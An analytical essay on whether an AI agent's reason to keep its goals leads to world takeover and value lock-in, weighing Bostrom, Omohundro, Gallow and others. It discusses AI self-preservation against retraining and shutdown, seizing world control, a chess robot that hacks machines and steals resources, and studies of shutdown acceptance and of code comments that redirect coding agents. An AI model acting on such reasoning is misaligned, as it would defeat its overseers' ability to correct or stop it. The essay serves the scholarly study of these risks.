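# From an AI Agent Keeping Its Goals to a Locked-In Future: The Premises in Between

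## Keeping one's goals, fixing the future, and the steps between

In decision theory and AI research, "agent" commonly means anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. People, companies, governments and computer programs can all be agents. An agent usually has a reason to stop others from changing its goals, because once they change, it will no longer work toward the old ones. Writers on advanced AI have discussed this reason since at least 2008. Some of them connect it with the possibility that a powerful machine, or a group of people equipped with such machines, might fix the values that govern the world more or less permanently, an outcome usually called lock-in.

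The argument from keeping one's goals to fixing the future can look very short. *Value lock-in notes* (2021), by the physicist Jess Riedel, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that performs almost all tasks at least as well as humans do. Riedel holds that an AGI with stable goals will be able to fix them in place permanently, and that those goals could then largely dictate how the world develops. The philosopher William MacAskill makes an argument that also applies to humans in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI: "Whatever you value, it helps to continue to have power into the future". Other people want power too, so keeping it means fighting to entrench it.

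Both writers bring in further considerations, and neither offers the short version of the argument as a proof. But a reader can easily come away thinking that agents want to keep their goals, so a strong enough agent will take control, so the future gets locked in. Each "so" relies on an unstated claim about the world that could be false.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. If a robot's final goal is to win chess games, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, because the robot can't win without power.

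In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi. It would seem, then, that nobody could predict what such a machine will do without first learning its goal.

Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In a 2014 post for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher compares these goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, helps in nearly every environment, so unrelated lineages evolved it separately. Bostrom's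 examples for artificial agents are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already drawn up a similar list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called its members "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Unlike an urge, an instrumental reason lasts only as long as the means serve the end.

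### The argument for keeping one's goals

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation starts with self-improvement. A machine that can rewrite its own software can benefit greatly, because a better algorithm improves everything it does afterward, but a rewrite that subtly changes its goals will make its later actions go badly by its present standards. So it will study itself before making changes, and it will want a clear statement of its goals. Omohundro expects this statement to be a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

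*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the same material, illustrates the danger with an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist or a random mutation gave it the goal of burning books, the agent would work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. An agent that foresees this has a strong reason to protect the place where it stores its goals.

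Bostrom derives the instrumental goal he calls *goal-content integrity* in a single step. An agent is more likely to act in the future to realize its present final goals if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

The agent judges outcomes by its present goals. Suppose the book lover expects to save 1,000 books a year for ten years, and expects that after the arsonist's tampering it would burn 1,000 a year instead. The difference is 20,000 books. Its later self would enjoy the fires, but the agent gives this no weight because it does not now value enjoyment of fires. The strength of its reason to prevent the tampering can be calculated. If the chance of tampering is 1 percent, the expected loss is 200 books, and an agent that cares only about books should spend effort worth up to 200 books on removing the danger.

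Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals whenever it learns something new. He adds that for software, keeping its goals may matter more than staying alive in the ordinary sense. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine need not preserve any particular body, as long as something with the same final goals carries on the work. Bostrom and Omohundro both list exceptions in which an agent does better by changing its goals.

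The step supports a conclusion only about one agent's own goals. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik agrees that agents who plan for consequences have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but he finds it very unclear whether a whole civilization will ever stop its values from drifting.

### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in. Under this definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterward, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

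Suppose that ten value systems each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing in the long run. An event then raises one system's chance to 95 percent, and the other nine share the remaining 5 percent. This is a clear case of lock-in. If the event had instead left five systems at 19 percent each and five at 1 percent each, the future would have narrowed by about half, and whether to call it lock-in would be partly a matter of taste. MacAskill considers this definition the best available. He treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that early events have lasting and foreseeable effects on later ones, and he accepts that no sharp line separates it from smaller amounts.

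The test's result also depends on whose uncertainty it measures. When they discuss how stable an institution is, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a hyper-informed observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilizations similar to ours, and who treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random. The same observer suits the definition of lock-in. If this observer could forecast our long-run values today, no later event could lock them in, even if it surprised the rest of us.

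Their first examples of lock-in involve no one guarding any goals. They include human extinction and a future in which many independent groups send out waves of space settlers in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible. This argument concerns what they call *global value lock-in*. Powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before it happens, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilization ends. They also count shorter episodes that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. For example, a lock-in that ended after a billion years, when our descendants met an alien civilization, would qualify.

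An older way of defining lock-in is by what people are able to change. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) describes the loss of humanity's long-term potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In a definition that Finnveden and his co-authors quote, Ord ties lock-in to key aspects of a civilization's future that are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's entry *Value lock-in* similarly defines value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered.

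The two tests give different answers when a ruler could change course but never will. Suppose an immortal emperor could abolish the state religion at any time but will never wish to. The religion is hard to call locked in under Ord's test, because one person can end it, but it is clearly locked in under the uncertainty test, because the observer knows what will happen. MacAskill prefers the uncertainty test because he regards such cases as central to what people worry about. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly object that calling change impossible requires specifying for whom, and which options they have, which is awkward when the relevant beings were built to dislike certain changes. It is unclear, for example, whether a machine is unable to do what its designers made sure it would never want to do.

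As its authors admit, the uncertainty test does not distinguish between a person who rashly imposes today's best guess about the good society and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The test works well enough for asking whether lock-in will happen, but an account of what makes lock-in bad would have to tell these two cases apart.

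Lock-in can occur even if much continues to change. MacAskill gives the example of a world in which either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The system of government might change dramatically in either case. But if much of what eventually happens still depends on which country became dominant, its rise has narrowed the long-run future.

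### Two words for dominance

Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so might a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no one can thwart, or a moral code that all agents follow and enforce on one another. A world government that ruled only Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of the planet.

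A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position of superiority large enough to let an agent achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because an agent able to wreck civilization may still be unable to run it or to survive the counterattack.

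A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that one agent has over the others. It can produce a singleton, which is a way of organizing the world, because an agent far enough ahead could stop everyone else from catching up. But that agent might choose not to use its lead, and a singleton might also form by treaty without anyone in the lead.

### The argument written out

With these terms, the short inference can be written out in steps that a critic can examine one by one. It starts with Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that the agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals. Five premises then lead from that claim to lock-in.

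1. Threat premise: the main threats to the agent's goals come from its surroundings, so controlling the surroundings would remove them.
2. Cost premise: controlling the world is the best defense available to the agent, once it has counted the costs and risks.
3. Power premise: some goal-preserving agent can gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Scope premise: an agent that dominates the world to protect its own goals thereby fixes the values that govern the whole world.
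5. Duration premise: the resulting control lasts for a very long time, at least millions of years.

If all these premises are true, and the agent acts competently on its reasons, global value lock-in follows. The threat and cost premises explain why an agent that wants to keep its goals would also want to control the world. The power premise establishes that it has the means to do so. The scope premise extends the argument from one agent's safety to everyone's values, and the duration premise distinguishes lock-in from a long reign.

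The argument requires all five premises. For each one, there is a possible world in which the other four hold, or would hold if their conditions arose, but the world's long-run values do not become locked in.

- Threat: a machine takes over the world and rules it securely for millions of years, but its goals keep shifting because every round of self-improvement slightly rewrites them. Whatever the machine currently values governs the whole world, and no observer can forecast what that will be ten thousand years on.
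- Cost: a machine faces danger only from outsiders and has the strength to conquer them, but it can protect its goals just as well, at a thousandth of the price and risk, by hiding sealed copies of itself in remote places. It hides the copies, leaves everyone else alone, and the world's values go on changing.
- Power: ten machines each conclude that ruling the world would be their best protection, and each is too weak to overcome the other nine. Alliances form and dissolve, the balance tips one way and then another, and no set of values settles in.
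- Scope: a machine gains unshakable dominance and uses it to enforce a single rule, that no one may tamper with the machine. Under that rule states and peoples keep their own power over everything else, and their values diverge, compete and change for millions of years.
- Duration: a machine seizes the world, imposes its values on every powerful actor, and falls three centuries later to a fault that it failed to foresee. What comes afterwards is as hard to predict as it was before the machine arose.

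These cases are deliberately simple, and the fact that they are possible doesn't show how probable they are. Several have counterparts in the literature. Tomasik worries about drift during self-improvement, and about minds and societies whose "goals" emerge from many interacting parts, so that there is no single component to protect. Bostrom describes a machine singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice in daily life, because it only enforces certain background conditions such as security. He adds that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing different goals. MacAskill allows that even a global dictator might later cede power, or reflect at length and arrive at different values, though he expects many dictators to prefer entrenchment. History also has many short reigns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted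 twelve years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. They argue that the causes of such collapses may not operate in the future.

Whether the scope case counts as lock-in depends on how finely one describes the outcome. The rule against tampering is a lasting feature of that world, so it is locked in on the before-and-after test. But *global value* lock-in has not happened, because powerful actors still adopt values from a wide and changing range. If the machine's rule left the states and peoples with no real power, global values would be locked in too. The result therefore depends largely on what an agent must take away from others to be safe from tampering.

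The premises must also all be true of the same agent at the same time, a condition that listing them separately tends to hide. Suppose there is a modest program whose goals are in danger from outsiders, and a superpower that could dominate the world but whose values nobody threatens. Together they satisfy nearly every premise, but the program cannot take over and the superpower has no defensive reason to. Even a single agent may satisfy the premises at different times, because it is most exposed to having its goals changed while it is weak, and much of the outside threat may be gone by the time it could dominate everyone else.

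The premises are necessary only for this route to lock-in. The world's values might also stabilize without a frightened agent bringing this about. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that values might settle by default if all major technologies had been invented, humans no longer aged, anyone could cheaply build AI systems with any goal they liked, and no goal gave its holder a competitive edge. Bostrom mentions another possibility, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Refuting the threat premise or the cost premise would therefore rule out only this route, which is not enough to show that lock-in is unlikely.

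### The special cases in Bostrom's paper

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that "many" intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue certain instrumental goals, and he limits his more dramatic claims to a narrower class of agents. This falls short of a general proof that intelligent machines will try to take over, though readers sometimes treat the paper as one.

On cognitive enhancement, he observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and that the drawbacks of extra intelligence can outweigh its benefits. He says an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent at least in the "special case" where its final goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps gain a decisive advantage.

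The strong claim about technology concerns a superintelligent singleton, which he describes as an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can set global policy alone. Such an agent would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. A long footnote lists reasons why even a singleton might hold back, such as the worry that a new technology could threaten its internal stability.

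The section on resources comes closest to the cost premise. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about a small region of space, perhaps its home planet. Once it can build a single self-reproducing probe, it can launch that probe to gather resources across much of the observable universe and use them to build ever stronger defenses around the region. After the launch, each further gain takes almost no effort, so even tiny improvements in safety are worth having. This argument does lead from protecting something to controlling a great deal, and it works because expansion takes so little effort when nobody is in the way.

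Bostrom writes that agents without the technology to expand using few resources may often find expansion not worthwhile. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. He writes that strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" for superintelligences that cannot be sure whether powerful rivals exist. Danaher notes in his summary that Bostrom "qualifies his own examples quite a bit".

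Bostrom's strongest passages assume an agent that is already dominant, or about to be, and infer far-reaching behavior from that. The short inference to lock-in instead starts from an ordinary wish to keep one's goals and concludes that the agent will pursue dominance. Those passages do not support this inference without a further argument that control is also worth pursuing when rivals fight back.

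Omohundro is less cautious. His claims cover almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, and he warns that even a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. All of this would be harmful, but a robot could do it without coming close to controlling the world.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who give the fullest case that lock-in could last, assume dominance. They ask what would happen if an institution already had uncontested military and economic power and aimed to keep it, or if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution. Their main claims are about what would be feasible with AGI, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do it. They leave open how an agent might come to hold such a position through concern for its own goals.

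## How strong an agent's reason to keep its goals is

Bostrom and Omohundro argue that an agent usually has some reason to protect its final goals. A weak reason might justify spending a few minutes making a backup, but the route to lock-in requires a reason strong enough to justify trying to control the world.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Bostrom's convergence thesis relies on inferring what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful for them to have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of success, the consequences of failure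 and the available alternatives.

People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks than humans do. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming small drawbacks means assuming something about the agent's desires, and Bostrom himself holds that we can't infer those from its intelligence. This reply is only partly convincing. Whether an agent minds spending ten years on a project depends on its desires, but the chance that the project fails depends mostly on the agent's abilities, so a more capable agent will fail less often whatever it wants.

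Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Most people pursue money, few rob banks for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek that much power, which is a much stronger claim than that they would seek some. Similarly, an agent can have a real reason to protect its goals and act on it by modest means.

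### The most that preservation can be worth

As with the book lover's 200 books, protecting a goal is worth at most the probability that the goal would otherwise change, multiplied by the value that the change would destroy.

Suppose the future is worth 100 to an agent if its goals stay the same and 10 if they change, and the chance of a change is 5 percent. If the agent does nothing, it can expect 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 95.5. If it removes the risk, it gets 100 minus whatever it gives up to do so. It should therefore give up at most 4.5, which is 5 percent of the 90 it stands to lose. For a measure that only halves the risk, the limit is 2.25.

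Protecting its goals can also require the agent to take a risk. Suppose it could remove the threat with a move that leaves it with nothing if it fails. The move is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 4.5 percent. If it failed one time in ten, its expected value would be 90, which is worse than doing nothing. Multiplying all the stakes by a million doesn't change this, because the agent would also have a million times more to lose.

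Alternatives lower the limit further. If the agent could cut the threat from 5 percent to 1 percent by giving up 1 unit of value, it would gain 3.6 units and come out 2.6 ahead. Removing the threat completely by giving up 4 units would leave it only 0.5 ahead, so it should choose the partial measure.

The ceiling can also be high. If the agent's developers are 90 percent likely to replace its goals next week, doing nothing is worth 19, and even a gamble that fails four times in five is slightly better. A 5 percent risk each year adds up to a 92 percent chance of at least one change within fifty years, so an agent with a distant goal faces a much greater risk of change than one that will finish its work within a week.

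### Judging the future by today's goals

This calculation assumes that the agent cares now about whether its present goal will be achieved after it gives that goal up. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires the agent to care about this. One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. In their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because there was no cake on Monday night and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

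A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that if Marian decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

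Another participant distinguishes two kinds of agent. One adds up the value of all future moments according to its present goals, so it will want to keep them. The other scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment, so it has no such reason to keep its present goals and would, if it could, give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepts that future AI systems may plausibly be of the kind that preserves its goals, and describes the paper's claim as the narrow one that instrumental rationality alone does not guarantee this. The critic's answer seems right for an agent that plans ahead by its present goals, and the ceiling applies. The paper's point still matters for predictions about every possible intelligent agent, because some might not plan this way.

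### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow also tests the convergence thesis with a mathematical model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents its desires by a function that gives every possible world a number for how well that world satisfies them. He reasons that if we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence, we should treat Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that numbers above and below it are equally likely, and that knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

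Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. But when there are more than two options, some can still be more likely than others to be the best, which leaves room for some biases.

One of them favors keeping desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*, or it can change them, after which it will certainly choose *a*. Suppose first that Sia cares only about which outcome it gets. If it prefers *a*, keeping and changing are equally good, and if it prefers *b*, keeping is better, so keeping its desires is never worse.

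If Sia may also care about the change itself, there are three worlds to compare: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If Sia keeps its desires, it gets the better of the first two, and if it changes them, it gets the third. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 percent likely to keep its desires. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability is exactly 2/3, because each world is equally likely to be the best and Sia can reach two of them only by keeping its desires. With nine outcomes to choose from later instead of two, the probability would be 9/10.

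These figures measure how many of the possible agents would prefer to keep their desires. An agent that barely prefers it counts as much as one that strongly prefers it. If each value is a random number between 0 and 100, the better of two draws averages about 67 and a single draw averages 50, so keeping one's desires is worth about 17 more on average. If keeping them meant giving up 20 points of value, only about 47 percent of agents would still keep them, and the bias would disappear.

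Gallow finds no similar general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He does find one toward choices that allow more choices later, but this can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Only one complete plan starts with the safe option, but many start with roulette, because Sia could plan to stop after any number of rounds. If Sia's desires are random and it settles on a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to play. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the delivery.

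The remaining bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally does this, and becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know in advance what a smarter version of itself will choose.

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow grants that a bias toward keeping desires may lead Sia to resist being shut down for modification, and that humans could be a lasting threat to its desires. He still thinks the step to catastrophe is unsupported. Depending on what Sia wants, humans may be useful to it in other ways, and other biases may outweigh this one in a complicated real decision. A bias can also make an outcome more likely while leaving it improbable. Gallow's example is that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion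 are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

### Actions that improve later options

A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objects that none of its models includes actions that improve the agent's later position. The commenter proposes a world described by a thousand numbers, which the agent can edit over a million steps. Each edit changes a number by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the agent has used a step to improve its technology.

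Gallow's even odds apply to any two complete plans, but the commenter is asking how the best plan begins. Suppose nine out of ten equally promising plans begin by improving technology. Then the best of the ten has a nine-in-ten chance of beginning that way, even though any two plans are evenly matched. Gallow replies that plans that seek power are more numerous but also leave more to chance. This creates two opposing biases, and he says he has no idea which is stronger. The commenter responds with a case in which the world is fully predictable and the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. Neither bias applies in this case, and the commenter still expects most agents to choose the improvement.

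This last step assumes that similar worlds have similar values, which Gallow's model excludes. In his model, each world's value is an independent draw, so a slightly different world is as likely to be a great improvement as a very different one, and bigger edits bring no advantage. Other commenters reject the independence assumption, since agents would presumably value similar worlds similarly. If they are right, small edits reach many worlds of nearly equal value, while bigger edits reach worlds that differ more in value, and the best of those will usually be better. This objection considerably weakens Gallow's negative findings about technology and resources, but it has little effect on his finding about desires, because an agent that keeps its desires also keeps control over later choices.

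The published paper keeps the draft's independence assumption and conclusions. One commenter doubts that random draws are informative at all, arguing that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that AI training actually produces. Gallow partly agrees. He adopts random draws for the sake of argument, and ends by calling for empirical work on which desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

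### When an agent does better by changing its goals

In some situations, even an agent that judges everything by its present goals should change them. In Gallow's example, an agent named Sia wants only to push the left button as often as possible. Each push of that button makes Sia want only to push the right one, and each push of the right one restores the original desire. Sia can't push the left button at all without changing its goal, so changing the goal is the best way to achieve it.

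Bostrom lists four factors that can give an agent reason to change its goals, two of which involve other agents. Under *social signaling*, others can see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly. An agent might miss good deals because nobody trusts it to do its part, and it could solve the problem by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify the change. If, by its old goals, it would gain 20 from the deals and lose 5 by keeping its promises, it should make the change. Under *social preferences*, others simply care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

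The other two factors can affect an agent that is alone. One is *preferences about its own goals*, such as a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. The other is *storage costs*, the resources used to store its goals. Suppose one clause of an agent's utility function matters only in a situation with a one in a thousand chance of arising, where it would improve the outcome by 100. The clause has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent should delete it if storing it uses resources worth 1.

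Bostrom notes that people also change their values willingly. Someone may decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. He suggests that such a person might already have a final goal of becoming someone who loves a child this way, or of experiencing parenthood.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a case in which a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The captor can read the machine's goal from its source code, and it offers a deal. If the machine refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain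 a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

Häggström says the machine would accept under both classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed approach developed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail. He expects superintelligent agents to change their final goals "rarely or never" outside special game-theoretic situations like this one. If a machine gave up paperclips because it had found a worthier goal, he would conclude that its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips. This makes the stability of final goals partly a matter of definition, and someone watching an agent pursue paperclips today can't tell whether its full goal includes a condition for switching.

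Threats and deals can change an agent's goals only while others can hurt it or have something to offer it. Bostrom's two social exceptions would hardly apply to an agent that already dominated the world, and it would have no captor to fear. It would then have reason to change its goals only to save the resources needed to store them, or because of its own preferences about what its goals should be. An agent that already has power therefore has a stronger reason to keep its goals fixed than one still living among equals.

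### Sharadin's challenge

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of the agent's goals. A natural suggestion is that an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and Artie will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing but not if he does anything else. Doing nothing can't promote his goal, because it can't make success more likely than the baseline does, even though it is the only way he will get the job.

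Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other specific action. A man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That gives him an instrumental reason to eat people rather than poison, but the rest of us need to worry only if he is likely to face that choice.

Sharadin applies this to the pursuit of extreme amounts of resources, and says the argument also covers power and influence. Nearly every agent does better pursuing extreme resources than none, but agents will rarely have only those two options. A preference for extreme over moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't support it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

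Philosophers have also proposed that an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal's content more closely. Sharadin says this doesn't support the argument, because an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which the buyer has the gum.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers that having resources is different from pursuing them, because pursuing extreme amounts is usually harder than pursuing moderate amounts and can fail in more damaging ways. He also sees no reason to assume that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals.

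Bostrom partly answers the cases of modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to count them repeatedly, since each count makes it slightly more certain of success. He says it would keep doing this as long as it had nothing better to do and acquiring the resources had no relevant downside. But the gain soon becomes tiny. If the agent is already 99.9 percent sure of success, all the resources in the universe can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so a plan to seize them that had even a 1 percent chance of causing failure would make success less likely. Sharadin suspects that dangerous instrumental reasons, where they exist, are usually extremely weak.

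His argument still leaves agents with a reason to keep their goals, since keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. But it shows that the strength of a reason to seize control depends on the alternative. Control may look attractive to an agent that would otherwise be certain to lose its goals, and much less so to one that can protect them more easily.

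## Which threats to an agent's goals control of the world can remove

An agent that expects to lose its goals has a strong reason to act, but controlling the world helps only against the threats that control can remove. Take again the agent with a 5 percent chance of a change that would lose it 90 units of value. If other people and machines account for 4 of those 5 percentage points, removing the threat from them is worth at most 3.6 units. If they account for 1 point and the agent's own learning for the other 4, control is worth at most 0.9 units. If control also raised the risk from learning by 1 point, it would be worth nothing as a defense.

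According to the threat premise, the main dangers to an agent's goals come from its surroundings. The table sorts the dangers, except disasters that would destroy the agent.

| Threat | Source | What controlling the surroundings does |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the agent or shut it down | Outside | Removes it |
| Someone tampers with its code | Outside | Removes it |
| Hostile persuasion | Outside | Reduces it, since arguments also arise without an enemy |
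| Competition that favors other goals | Outside | Removes it between rivals, but not among the agent's own parts |
| Drift through learning | Inside | Reduces it, since the agent can choose what it learns from |
| A new picture of the world that leaves the goal undefined | Inside | Leaves it alone, unless the agent stops all inquiry |
| Reflection on its own values | Inside | Leaves it alone, with the same exception |
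| Flawed successors | Inside | Reduces it, by removing the need to hurry |
| Copies that diverge | Inside | Leaves it alone or makes it worse |

### Dangers from other agents

An agent that controlled all access to its computers would be safe from vandals and from developers who wanted to retrain it or switch it off. Shutdown threatens a goal only if nothing else will carry the goal on. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They trained five open models on plain statements, which expressed no preferences, about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its running process or its goal. They then proposed to shut each model down and give its work to an identical copy. Before this training, the models approved 47 percent of the time, while the versions trained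 to identify with their goal approved 95 percent of the time. When the replacement was an unrelated model, the goal-identified versions approved only 52 percent of the time. These are answers to imagined situations, but they fit Bostrom's point that software can care more about its goal than about any particular body.

Control of the world protects an agent's goals less well against persuasion. An agent can silence hostile speakers, but a document, a measurement or its own thinking can also persuade it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that comments in a program's code can draw programming agents away from their instructions. The agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but they resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. An attacker who could add comments might therefore invent a security problem to make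 an agent ignore its orders. An agent that controlled everyone who writes code could stop the attacker from adding comments, but an honest comment about a real security problem might have the same effect.

Competition from rivals can also change an agent's goals, even without an attack. If machines that care only about growth outgrow all the others, the others must imitate them or lose influence. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of agriculture, which led people to live closer together and probably moved societies from egalitarian values toward hierarchical ones. They find it implausible that any new technology would favor one set of values so strongly that a powerless group could overtake a dominant coalition that had as many loyal machines as it wanted. Dominance would therefore end this pressure between rivals. But the pressure could continue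 inside the dominant agent, for instance if the agent made the most copies of the departments that were best at winning computers for themselves.

### Changes an agent would choose

An agent that no one else threatens could still rewrite its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically which agents would do so. Their agents act in steps, each with a utility between 0 and 1, and each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor. In one example, a machine designed to win chess games finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

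Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. A steady utility of *u* per step is then worth *u* + 0.9*u* + 0.81*u* + … = 10*u*. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.5 per step, and that a machine that no longer had chess as its goal would earn 0.1 per step by the original standard. Whether the machine uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the goal it will have at that point. It expects 10 if it uses the bug and 5 if it doesn't, so it uses the bug.
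- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present goal, but it predicts that it will go on playing as it does now whatever it does to itself. It expects 5 either way, so it might ruin itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present goal and foresees that the change would spoil its play. It expects 1 if it uses the bug and 5 if it doesn't, so it leaves its goal alone.

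Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent will not modify its utility function, but the proof assumed that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change.

These results don't depend on how much of the world the agent controls. A hedonistic agent would rewrite its goal even if it ruled the world, and a realistic agent would keep its goal even if it were confined to one laptop. The right kind of foresight therefore fully protects an agent's goals against changes that the agent makes knowingly.

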